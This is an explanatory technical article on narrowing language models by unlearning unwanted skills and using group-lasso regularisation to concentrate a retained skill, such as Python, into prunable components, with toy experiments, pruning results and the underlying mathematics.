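# Regularisation that moves wanted skills into a keepable part of a neural network while unlearning the rest

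## Background: keeping some of a network's skills and removing others

A neural network turns an input into an output using many numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. General-purpose language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn many abilities this way. A single model can write Python, translate Korean, do school arithmetic and answer questions about Roman history. Narrowing a model means keeping some of these abilities and removing the rest. One way to try this is to train the model a little further with an extra penalty that aims to concentrate the wanted abilities in parts of the network that an engineer can keep, so that the other parts can be removed.

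Someone may want to keep only the Python skills of a general language model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies this case with Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters. One motive is efficiency, since a general model used as a coding assistant stores a great deal that no programmer will need, and every stored parameter takes up memory and computing time. Another is safety, since a model with little besides Python has fewer abilities that could help somebody build a weapon, and a narrower network may be easier to understand and verify. More speculatively, Michaud and colleagues hope that people who relied on many narrow tools might run less risk of losing control of their AI, because acting autonomously in the world requires broad abilities.

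There is also a practical argument for starting from what to keep. Removing harmful abilities one at a time requires listing them, and the list has no obvious end. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) specified only a field to retain, such as medicine, and trained the model towards random-looking predictions on everything else. On one test set, jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) succeeded 52.5% of the time against the original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 21% after conventional unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples, and 0.0% after exclusive unlearning. The average score on medical multiple-choice questions fell only from 36.7% to 36.1%. The score on grade-school maths fell from 13.1% to 0.5%, as intended for a medical model.

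Training a small specialist from scratch may not work. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network on the retained data alone, it never acquired basic language and scored close to zero. This is why researchers are interested in starting from a general model and cutting it down.

### Skills as performance on data

A loss function turns a network's errors into a single number. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over all the tokens in the text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower this average.

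That gives a workable definition of a skill: the ability to do well on one distribution of inputs. If $D_N$ is the narrow distribution, here Python documents, then the model has the Python skill to the extent that

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

is low, where $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of the network with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the correct continuation of the input $x$, and $L$ is the loss. Michaud and colleagues drew their $D_N$ from a collection of code on GitHub. Accuracy can stand in for loss. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, measured Python by the programming problems of a benchmark called MBPP and elementary maths by the word problems of another, GSM8K.

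A model could predict Python source files well and still write poor programs, so prediction accuracy and program quality are different measures of Python skill. The choice of data also determines which other skills the model keeps. Python files contain many English comments, so a model that predicts these files well has to keep some English.

The retain set holds examples of what the model should keep, and the forget set holds examples of what it should lose. In work on privacy, the two together make up the original training data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms more loosely, for curated examples of wanted and unwanted abilities that need not come from the training data. This looser sense is the one that suits skills. Someone who wants a model to keep only its Python skills may have a retain set but no forget set, because "everything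 else" is hard to sample.

### The parts one can delete

A prunable component is a unit that an engineer can delete whole. All of its parameters form a group, whose contents depend on the kind of component.

Take a neuron in a simple network. It multiplies its inputs by a set of in-weights $w$, adds a bias $b$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$, and passes the result $\phi(w\cdot x+b)$ to the next layer through a set of out-weights. The group is the in-weights, the bias and the out-weights, and deleting the neuron takes out all three. Modern language models mostly have gated layers, in which every neuron has two sets of in-weights. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, write the layer's activations as

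$$h=\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and a third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, carries $h$ back out of the layer. To delete neuron $j$, they remove row $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and of $W_{\text{up}}$ and column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The layer gets narrower by one and otherwise works as before.

An attention head is the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key weights determine which earlier tokens it draws on, its value weights determine what to take from them, and a block of the layer's output projection passes the result on. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes deleting a head as removing its block of the output projection along with its query, key and value weights.

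The residual stream carries a list of numbers for each token through the model, from the first layer to the last. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Deleting one dimension of the stream therefore means deleting every parameter that reads from it or writes to it, which removes a thin slice of the weight matrices in every layer.

Experts are small sub-networks found only in mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Recent open models have dozens to hundreds of experts per layer, according to *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026). *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) describes a clean deletion, which removes both the expert's weights and the router's row for scoring that expert. If fewer experts remain than the router normally picks, the number it picks is also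 reduced. An engineer who leaves the router unchanged has to decide what the layer should compute when the router picks a deleted expert.

Expert pruning already produces narrow models. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) reports that translation stayed stable under heavy pruning. The remaining skill was closer to translation in general than to the specific examples used for pruning. A model pruned on examples of translation out of English still translated well into English, and languages absent from the examples held up about as well as those included.

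### Regularisation, pruning and distillation

Regularisation methods are additions to training that are usually meant to improve generalisation, which is performance on data outside the training set. Many add a penalty on the weights, so that training minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, where the number $\lambda$ sets how much loss to accept in exchange for a smaller penalty. Regularisation helps less reliably than its popularity suggests. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) reports tests on ten datasets in which a penalty term improved results on tables of numbers but not on images. When narrowing a model, the penalty is mainly meant to change which weights the network uses, rather than to improve generalisation.

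Pruning removes parameters from a network, usually those that score lowest on some measure of importance. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole groups of them and so leaves a smaller network. Both reduce performance, and the standard remedy is recovery training, which is further training on the wanted data after pruning. Siam and colleagues removed about 35% of the feed-forward neurons from a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.5% to 57.9%, and a short round of recovery training raised it to 73.8%. When they removed 20%, accuracy fell to 85.7% and rose to 88.3% after recovery training.

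Distillation leaves the original network, the teacher, unchanged and trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. Someone who wants to keep only Python skills can distil on Python documents alone. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, it can have fewer weights than the teacher and start from random ones. The drawback is the compute needed to train a network from scratch.

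### Three goals under one name

Unlearning is the awkward word in this field, because researchers use it for at least three goals.

One is to erase the influence of particular training examples. This is the original meaning, and privacy law gave it much of its force: a person asks a company to delete their data, and a model has already trained on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to delete. Training involves chance, so compare distributions of models rather than single ones. Unlearning succeeds if

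$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big)\le\tau,$$

that is, if the distribution of the altered model $\Theta'$ lies within a tolerance $\tau$ of the distribution that retraining without $F$ would produce. Nothing here requires the model to fail on $F$. If the remaining data cover the same ground, a perfectly unlearned model still gives the right answers.

Another goal is to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen. The forget set is then only a sample of that knowledge, and the removal has to extend to everything like it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) therefore require the result to match a model trained without any example of the concept, including examples outside the forget set. They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes, which still recognises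 circles after two of its many circle examples are erased, but recognises none once the concept is removed.

Removing a skill is a different problem again, because often no set of documents contains the skill. Triantafillou and colleagues leave out general capabilities such as edge detection, which may arise from many examples. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Removing every example of check left much of the skill in place, so "the model one would get without the data" is a poor definition of a model without the skill. Skill removal therefore has to be judged by measuring performance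 on the unwanted distribution directly.

Researchers have proposed nearly opposite definitions of "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for erasing examples, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing concepts. Narrowing a model to Python fits neither definition well. It is what Li and colleagues call "skill unlearning", applied to every skill except Python.

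### Suppressed and removed skills

Poor performance on the unwanted distribution is still not enough, because the skill may only be suppressed, meaning that it is absent from the outputs but returns after a little further training. Relearning a removed skill takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. In the medical models of Sasaki and colleagues, the unwanted skill was only suppressed. After further training on just 400 general-purpose examples, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time.

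A network's outputs alone cannot show whether a skill has been removed or only suppressed. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model trained on English and Korean. They also trained an "oracle" on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs almost matched on both Korean and English text. By any behavioural measure, the bilingual model had lost its Korean, but when both models were then trained on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so the difference came from the weights the bilingual model had before the imitation training.

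A relearning test trains the model on other data after the removal and measures how fast the unwanted skill returns. Using fresh examples of the skill shows how much training an attacker with such examples would need to recover it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test whose results are harder to attribute to new learning. They trained "unlearned" models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level, even though they could not be inferred from the training data.

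A relearning test also needs a comparison model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Undoing RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget set, took 13 million tokens of biology text, while models trained on data with the biology filtered out needed 85 to 92 million. In chess, Marosi and Antal reported a gap of 5 to 20 times, depending on how the skill had been removed.

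More capable models need less training to learn a skill they never had. Marosi and Antal withheld 97% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language, from a 7-billion-parameter model. The model later closed half of its gap to the ordinary model with 2.1% of the tokens that the ordinary model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Quick relearning therefore does not by itself prove that a skill was suppressed rather than removed. The fair comparison is with a model of similar general ability that never had the skill. In a strong model, even true removal may delay relearning only modestly.

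### Moving skills before cutting

Deleting weights removes whatever they hold, but pruning shrinks a network without picking out particular knowledge. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes pruning from unlearning for this reason. If the Python skill and everything else occupied separate neurons, pruning could serve as unlearning, because one could keep the Python neurons and delete the rest. In ordinary networks, however, skills tend to share neurons.

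Michaud and colleagues propose rearranging the network's skills before removing any components. They continue training on Python alone and add a penalty, the group lasso, that grows with the magnitude of the weights in each group. Groups that don't help predict Python then shrink towards zero, because nothing in the training data counteracts the penalty on them. Where the Python skill is spread thinly over many components, concentrating it in fewer can lower the penalty. If that works, the same training erodes the unwanted skills and gathers the Python skill into components worth keeping, without a forget set.

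## Why skills do not sit in separate components by default

The extra penalty is useful only if ordinary training leaves skills so mixed that pruning alone would fail. This is hard to check in language models, because nobody can say exactly where one skill ends and the next begins. Michaud and colleagues therefore started with small networks and an artificial task whose skills have exact boundaries.

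### A task with exact boundaries

The task is compositional multitask sparse parity, or CMSP. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input is a string of $m+n$ bits, of which the first $m$ are control bits and the other $n$ are task bits. Every control bit $t$ has its own fixed set $I_t$ of $k$ positions among the task bits, and no two of these sets overlap. The correct label is the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on:

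$$y=\bigoplus_{t\,:\,c_t=1}\;\bigoplus_{i\in I_t}x_i,$$

where $c_t$ is control bit $t$, $x_i$ is task bit $i$, and $\oplus$ is addition that keeps only odd or even. A sample with one control bit on is atomic, and a sample with several on is composite. The network has to work out the sets $I_t$ from labelled examples.

Suppose $m=3$, $n=9$ and $k=3$, with positions numbered from 0, $I_0=\{0,4,7\}$, $I_1=\{1,3,8\}$, $I_2=\{2,5,6\}$ and task bits 101100110. If only control bit 0 is on, the relevant bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the label is 0. If only control bit 1 is on, they are 0, 1 and 0, so the label is 1. If both are on, three of the six relevant bits are 1, so the label is 1, which is also the parity of the two atomic labels, 0 and 1. A network that can already solve the atomic subtasks needs only one more step to solve the composite one, so the composite subtask is much faster to learn when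 trained alongside them.

For the pruning experiments, Michaud and colleagues used $m=6$, $n=18$ and $k=3$, and trained on two "skill trees". One tree has the atomic subtasks {0}, {1} and {2} and their composite {0,1,2}. The other has {3}, {4} and {5} and their composite {3,4,5}. Nine task bits determine the answer to {0,1,2}, and the other nine determine the answer to {3,4,5}. The bits are random, so solving one composite doesn't help with the other. The data therefore don't require a trained network to use the same neurons for both.

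### Scoring components and deleting the lowest

To decide what to delete, one needs a measure of how much each component matters for the wanted skill. The ablation score is the direct one. Delete the component, run the network on the narrow distribution $D_N$, and see how far the loss moves:

$$s_g=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)-L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\big]\Big|.$$

Here $g$ is the group of parameters in the component, and $\theta_g^*$ is the full set of weights with that group set to zero. Because the score uses an absolute value, a component whose deletion would *improve* the wanted skill gets a high score, as if it were important, and is kept. The average is taken inside the absolute value, so a component that helps on half the samples and hurts equally on the other half scores zero.

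Ablation scores need a separate round of evaluation for every component, which is too slow for a language model with a great many neurons. The attribution score replaces the experiment with a linear estimate:

$$\hat{s}_g=\Big|\sum_{i\in g}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(-\theta_i)\Big|.$$

The gradient $\partial L/\partial\theta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as weight $i$ changes. Deleting a component sets its weights to zero, which changes each weight $i$ in it by $-\theta_i$. We can predict the total change in loss by multiplying each weight's gradient by this change and adding up the results over the component's weights. One gradient computation is enough to make this prediction for every component.

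The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate as a component is reduced to zero. At an exact minimum of the loss on $D_N$, every gradient is zero, so every attribution score is zero too, however much damage a deletion would do. Michaud and colleagues compared the logarithms of the attribution scores and the measured effects of deletion in Llama-3.2-1B, on one batch of Python files. The correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. This is probably because deleting a dimension changes every layer at once, while a linear estimate is suited to small changes.

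With either score, the pruning rule is greedy. It deletes components from the lowest score upwards until the network is as small as desired. The rule uses no information about the unwanted skill, so {3,4,5} disappears only if the neurons it depends on happen to be ones that {0,1,2} does not need.

### Pruning networks without the penalty

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, with no penalty on the weights, until the networks had learned all eight subtasks. A plot of the connections was dense and showed no obvious structure. They then measured the ablation score of every hidden neuron on every subtask. In both layers, some neurons scored high on most of the subtasks, including subtasks from different trees.

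Next they tried to keep {0,1,2} and lose {3,4,5}. They scored each neuron on 2,000 samples of {0,1,2} and pruned greedily. Accuracy on {0,1,2} tended to fall quickly, but 1,000 steps of recovery training on {0,1,2} restored it, even in more heavily pruned networks. That is too few steps to learn a composite subtask from its own samples alone, so any recovery means that part of the original mechanism survived the pruning.

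By the same reasoning, a little training can serve as a relearning test for the other tree, {3,4,5}. Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as hard as they could while still being able to bring {0,1,2} back to 98% accuracy, then trained it briefly on {3,4,5}. Some of the skill often came back, which means pruning had suppressed {3,4,5} without removing it.

The result varied across repeats of the experiment, which used five network widths and five random seeds (the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training). In some networks, pruning for {0,1,2} permanently destroyed {3,4,5}. In others, the two were so entangled that {3,4,5} survived even the heaviest pruning that preserved {0,1,2}. Every network had the same task and some separated the trees, so the task does not require the trees to share neurons. But ordinary training does not reliably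 separate them.

### Why ordinary training mixes skills

The simplest explanation is that training does not reward keeping skills apart. The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have the same loss, even if one keeps its skills in separate components and the other mixes them together.

In some parts of a network, the individual components have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read the embeddings, the model computes exactly what it did before, but each dimension now holds a mixture of the original dimensions. They put the residual stream of a language model in the same class, so there is little reason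 to expect a "Python dimension" there. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This makes training more likely to line up meaningful properties with single neurons, but does not guarantee it.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons responding to only one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

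The best-known proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon.

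This works because the errors can be removed when only one feature is present. Each direction has length one, and a feature's reading is how far the stored vector points along its direction. If one feature is present with value 1, its own reading is 1. Its two neighbours, 72° away, are absent but have readings of $\cos 72°\approx 0.31$, and the two features on the far side have readings of $\cos 144°\approx -0.81$. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes all four false readings but shrinks the true one to 0.69. The scheme breaks down when several features are present together and their errors add up, so it is useful only when features are rare.

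Pruning cannot remove one feature from such a network without damaging others. At most one corner of the pentagon can lie exactly on an axis, so deleting either dimension damages at least four of the five features. Features can be far more crowded in a large network, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition has been established in toy networks but remains a hypothesis in language models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work showing that neurons can also become polysemantic in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and a sparsity penalty or noise during training can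 then keep them there. This is a slight concern for the group lasso, which is also a sparsity penalty, though it applies to whole groups of weights. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

The reason skills share neurons matters for narrowing. Further training could separate them with little loss of performance if they share neurons by accident, but would sacrifice some performance if they share because the network has no spare capacity. Unlearning the unwanted skills should free some capacity, which is a reason to unlearn and rearrange at the same time. Michaud and colleagues attribute the sharing in the CMSP networks to the lack of an incentive to separate skills, and describe polysemantic neurons and superposition as a related problem.

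There is good evidence that how entangled a network's skills are depends on how it is trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. For each of a set of simple behaviours, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that still performs the behaviour when the rest is removed. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss.

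### Evidence that some skills are localised

Entanglement is not the whole story, since people have been cutting particular skills out of ordinary language models for some time, with partial success. An early attempt is the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They needed a forget set as well as a retain set, and scored each neuron $n$ by

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{\text{Importance}(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},$$

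where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation on the dataset, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recomputed the scores on what was left, and repeated. Because this score is a ratio, a neuron that is busy on both datasets stays, while one that is only moderately busy on the forget set and silent on the retain set goes.

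The main test was to remove models' ability to predict code while keeping their ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model pruned, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. When pruning stopped at a 5% loss on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35%. So the neurons specialised only partly, and no amount of pruning removed the ability to predict code without also harming general text. Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from general text, which suggests that it would be difficult to keep Python while removing other programming languages.

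Some models were also easier to divide than others. Feed-forward neurons were clearly more specialised than attention neurons in OPT and Galactica, but hardly more so in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the reason is dropout, which switches off random units during training. OPT and Galactica were trained with it, and Pythia was not. They ran no relearning test because of the cost, so it is unknown how much of the coding skill was merely suppressed rather than removed.

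Much stronger localisation turned up in attention heads. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads whose removal does most harm to a given task. Finding five of them greedily in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues needed 100 to 400. They switched off a small random subset of heads, recorded the accuracy on the task, and repeated this $M$ times with different subsets. Then they solved

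$$\hat{x}=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\big\|y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\big\|_2^2+\lambda\|x\|_1.$$

The list $y$ holds the measured accuracies, the table $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each trial, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of switching off head $j$. The last term pushes most of the estimates to zero, which suits the assumption that only a few heads matter. The method also assumes that the effect of switching off several heads is the sum of their individual effects.

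They then set the outputs of the five heads with the largest effect to zero and tested the model in full. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on school maths (GSM8K) and Python problems (MBPP), each next to the average loss on four general benchmarks.

| Model | Maths lost | General lost | Code lost | General lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
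| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 2.2 |

Disabling five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths scores by only about 6 points, give or take 6. The maths heads that Bair and colleagues found with GSM8K also mattered on a separate arithmetic benchmark, where disabling them lowered the score by 60 points. Two of these heads accounted for most of that drop, and earlier research had linked them to reading the first and second numbers in a sum.

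Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise their skills more. The Llama results tend to support this, but the largest of the three Qwen models lost the least maths ability, and the smallest lost the most coding ability.

Two of their other findings are evidence against a clean division between skills. First, they had to filter out "universal heads", which nearly every skill needs. Switching off just one in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks. Second, they tested WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three subjects overlapped and no choice of heads to remove lowered the score much. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced the score to chance, but it also reduced the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test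 in the same format, to about chance. That head apparently helped the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject.

Some components of a network can make it worse at a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for heads whose removal improves performance. Removing at most three heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used in the search. Performance improved in all twelve combinations of model and task, mostly by one to three points.

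Their explanation uses a much simplified model with three attention heads and two equally common tasks. Both tasks include a number $U$, either 1 or −1. Task A requires the model to ignore $U$, and task B requires it to add $aU$ to the answer. Because the model cannot treat $U$ differently in the two tasks, the best compromise is to add $\tfrac{a}{2}U$ in both, which gives a squared error of $a^2/4$ on each. Nguyen and colleagues proved that training concentrates this conflicting feature in particular heads. Removing those heads reduces the error on task A to zero and raises the error on task B to $a^2$. So training does localise something in this model, even though it was not designed to. The two CMSP trees have no such conflict, because the control bits always show which task bits count.

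### Necessary and sufficient components

Switching off five attention heads can remove most of a model's maths ability even if its skills are mixed together across the network, because a component can be necessary for a skill without being sufficient for it. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the heads a task depends on and switched off most of the others, and the model did poorly on the task.

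Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to distinguish necessary components from sufficient ones. If part of a network needs both component A *and* component B to give the right output, both are necessary. Breaking either one breaks the output, and if both are broken, repairing only one does not restore it. If A *or* B is sufficient, breaking one changes nothing, so deleting components one at a time makes neither look important. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the same point for an idealised model, showing that with enough redundancy any one component can flip a decision although no single deletion would.

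Real models contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which start to do a job when the head that normally does it is removed. In one study the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so deleting the head showed only the remaining 30%. Greedy pruning can therefore remove a wanted skill if it uses scores from the intact network. When two neurons cover for each other, both score low, so the rule deletes both and the network loses the skill. Partly for this reason, Pochinkov and Schoots recomputed their scores after each step, with slightly better results. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning rule might have separated the CMSP skills better than theirs did.

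Breaking a skill is therefore much easier than extracting it, which is what narrowing a model requires. An engineer can break maths by finding one part it cannot work without, but keeping maths while deleting everything else means finding every part it depends on, including the universal heads and anything else it shares with other skills. In Llama-3.2-1B, after enough recovery training, choosing neurons by attribution score was no better than choosing them at random.

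Breaking a skill by removing one link also leaves the rest of its machinery in place, and a little training might reconnect it. Bair and colleagues did not test this, since they damaged skills to locate them, not to unlearn them. Locating a skill may not help to unlearn it. *LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a test for unlearning methods, cites earlier studies in which the success of unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods had picked out.

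## The group lasso objective, step by step

Michaud and colleagues take a network that has finished its general training and train it further to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_N}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)\big]+\lambda\sum_{g\in G}\|\theta_g\|_2,\qquad \|\theta_g\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

The first term is the average loss on the wanted data, and the second is the group lasso penalty. $G$ is the set of all groups, one for each prunable component. $\theta_g$ is the vector of weights in group $g$, and the L2 norm $\|\theta_g\|_2$ is its length. As before, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

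Because of the square root, the group lasso penalty is lower when the non-zero weights share a group than when they are spread across groups. Suppose a network has two groups of two weights each, and its only non-zero weights are 3 and 4. If both are in the same group, the penalty is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. If they are in different groups, it is $3+4=7$. In both cases, a penalty on squared weights would be 25 and a penalty on absolute values would be 7.

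### From regression to neural networks

Statisticians developed penalties of this kind to choose which measurements to keep in a model. A linear regression predicts a quantity by multiplying each of several measurements by a coefficient and adding up the results. With many measurements, the coefficients become unreliable and hard to interpret. Ridge regression, the older remedy, penalises the squared coefficients, which makes them smaller but leaves all of them in the model. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, which limits the sum of their absolute values instead. In the simplest case, where the measurements are uncorrelated and on the same scale, ridge regression multiplies every coefficient by the same factor. The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, so measurements with small coefficients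 drop out of the model. On data from prostate cancer patients, the lasso kept three of eight measurements.

Some variables need more than one coefficient. A patient's blood group, for example, has four possible values and enters a regression as three yes-or-no variables, and it makes little sense to keep two of these and drop the third. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, therefore penalised the length of each group of coefficients, using a formula they credit to Bakin (1999). They note that the plain lasso often selects more variables than necessary in such cases, and that its selection can depend on how the analyst encodes the variables.

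Neural networks have natural groups too, and by 2016 several teams were using the group lasso to shrink these networks. *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to image networks, with groups ranging from single filters (small pattern detectors) to whole layers. One of the networks classified handwritten digits and had hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons. The penalty reduced these to 294 and 166, while the error rate fell slightly, from 1.43% to 1.34%. It also removed every connection to 40% of the input pixels. Most of these pixels were near the edge of the picture, where people rarely write, so their connections had done little to reduce the loss.

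Wen and colleagues usually started from a trained network in 2016, as Michaud and colleagues did in 2025. The important difference was the training data. Wen and colleagues kept training on everything the network was supposed to do, so the penalty removed only the parts that no task needed much. Michaud and colleagues trained on the wanted skill alone, so the penalty could also remove parts that only other skills needed.

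Training on a narrow task with such a penalty can serve purposes other than unlearning. *Structured Output Regularization* (Ewen, Diaz-Rodriguez and Ramsay, 2025) adapts general image networks to medical scans using very few labelled examples. The method freezes most of the weights, gives each frozen filter an adjustable multiplier with a lasso penalty, and puts a group lasso penalty on the first layer that is still learning. Filters whose multipliers reach zero can then be removed. The method was meant to produce a smaller network that did not overfit, and the loss of other abilities was incidental.

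### Why whole groups go to zero

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, so each term acts like a force on each group. For a non-zero group, the gradient of $\|\theta_g\|_2$ is $\theta_g/\|\theta_g\|_2$, a vector of length one. The penalty therefore pulls the group towards zero with a force of exactly $\lambda$, however long or short the group is. If the group comes to rest at a non-zero value, the wanted loss must be pushing back just as hard:

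$$\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathbb{E}_{D_N}[L]=-\lambda\,\frac{\theta_g}{\|\theta_g\|_2}.$$

The norm has a sharp corner at zero, like the tip of a cone, so the condition is different there. The group stays at zero as long as the gradient of the wanted loss at that point has norm at most $\lambda$. With a penalty that has no corner, even a small gradient would move the group away from zero.

A model with one number per neuron shows the consequences. Let $r$ be the norm of a neuron's group, and let $r_0=2$ be its value before the penalty. Suppose that the wanted loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h(r-r_0)^2$ when the norm moves away from $r_0$, so that a large $h$ means the wanted skill depends heavily on the neuron. Training then minimises

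$$\tfrac{1}{2}h(r-r_0)^2+\lambda r,\qquad r\ge 0.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r=r_0-\lambda/h$. If that is negative, the best allowed value is $r=0$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the value Michaud and colleagues used for their CMSP networks, a neuron with $h=0.01$ settles at $2-0.1=1.9$. For a neuron with $h=0.0004$, the formula gives $2-2.5=-0.5$, so its norm goes to zero. The same happens to any neuron with $h$ at or below $\lambda/r_0=0.0005$. An unused neuron has $h=0$, so only the penalty acts on it, and its norm falls at a steady rate until it reaches zero.

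Weight decay, the most common penalty in deep learning, replaces $\lambda r$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$. Its pull toward zero is $\lambda r$, which weakens as the neuron shrinks. The neuron settles at $r = hr_0/(h+\lambda)$, which is above zero whenever $h$ is.

| Neuron | $h$ | Final norm, group lasso | Final norm, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important to the wanted skill | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.82 |
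| Slightly useful | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Unused | 0 | 0, in finite time | approaches 0 but never gets there |

In the last row, the two penalties differ in how fast they shrink the unused neuron as well as in where its norm ends up. We measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each step). The group lasso removes the neuron at time $r_0/\lambda=2000$. Under weight decay, the norm declines exponentially and has fallen only to 0.27 by then. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same exponential decline in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* for ReLU neurons that are inactive on all the training data.

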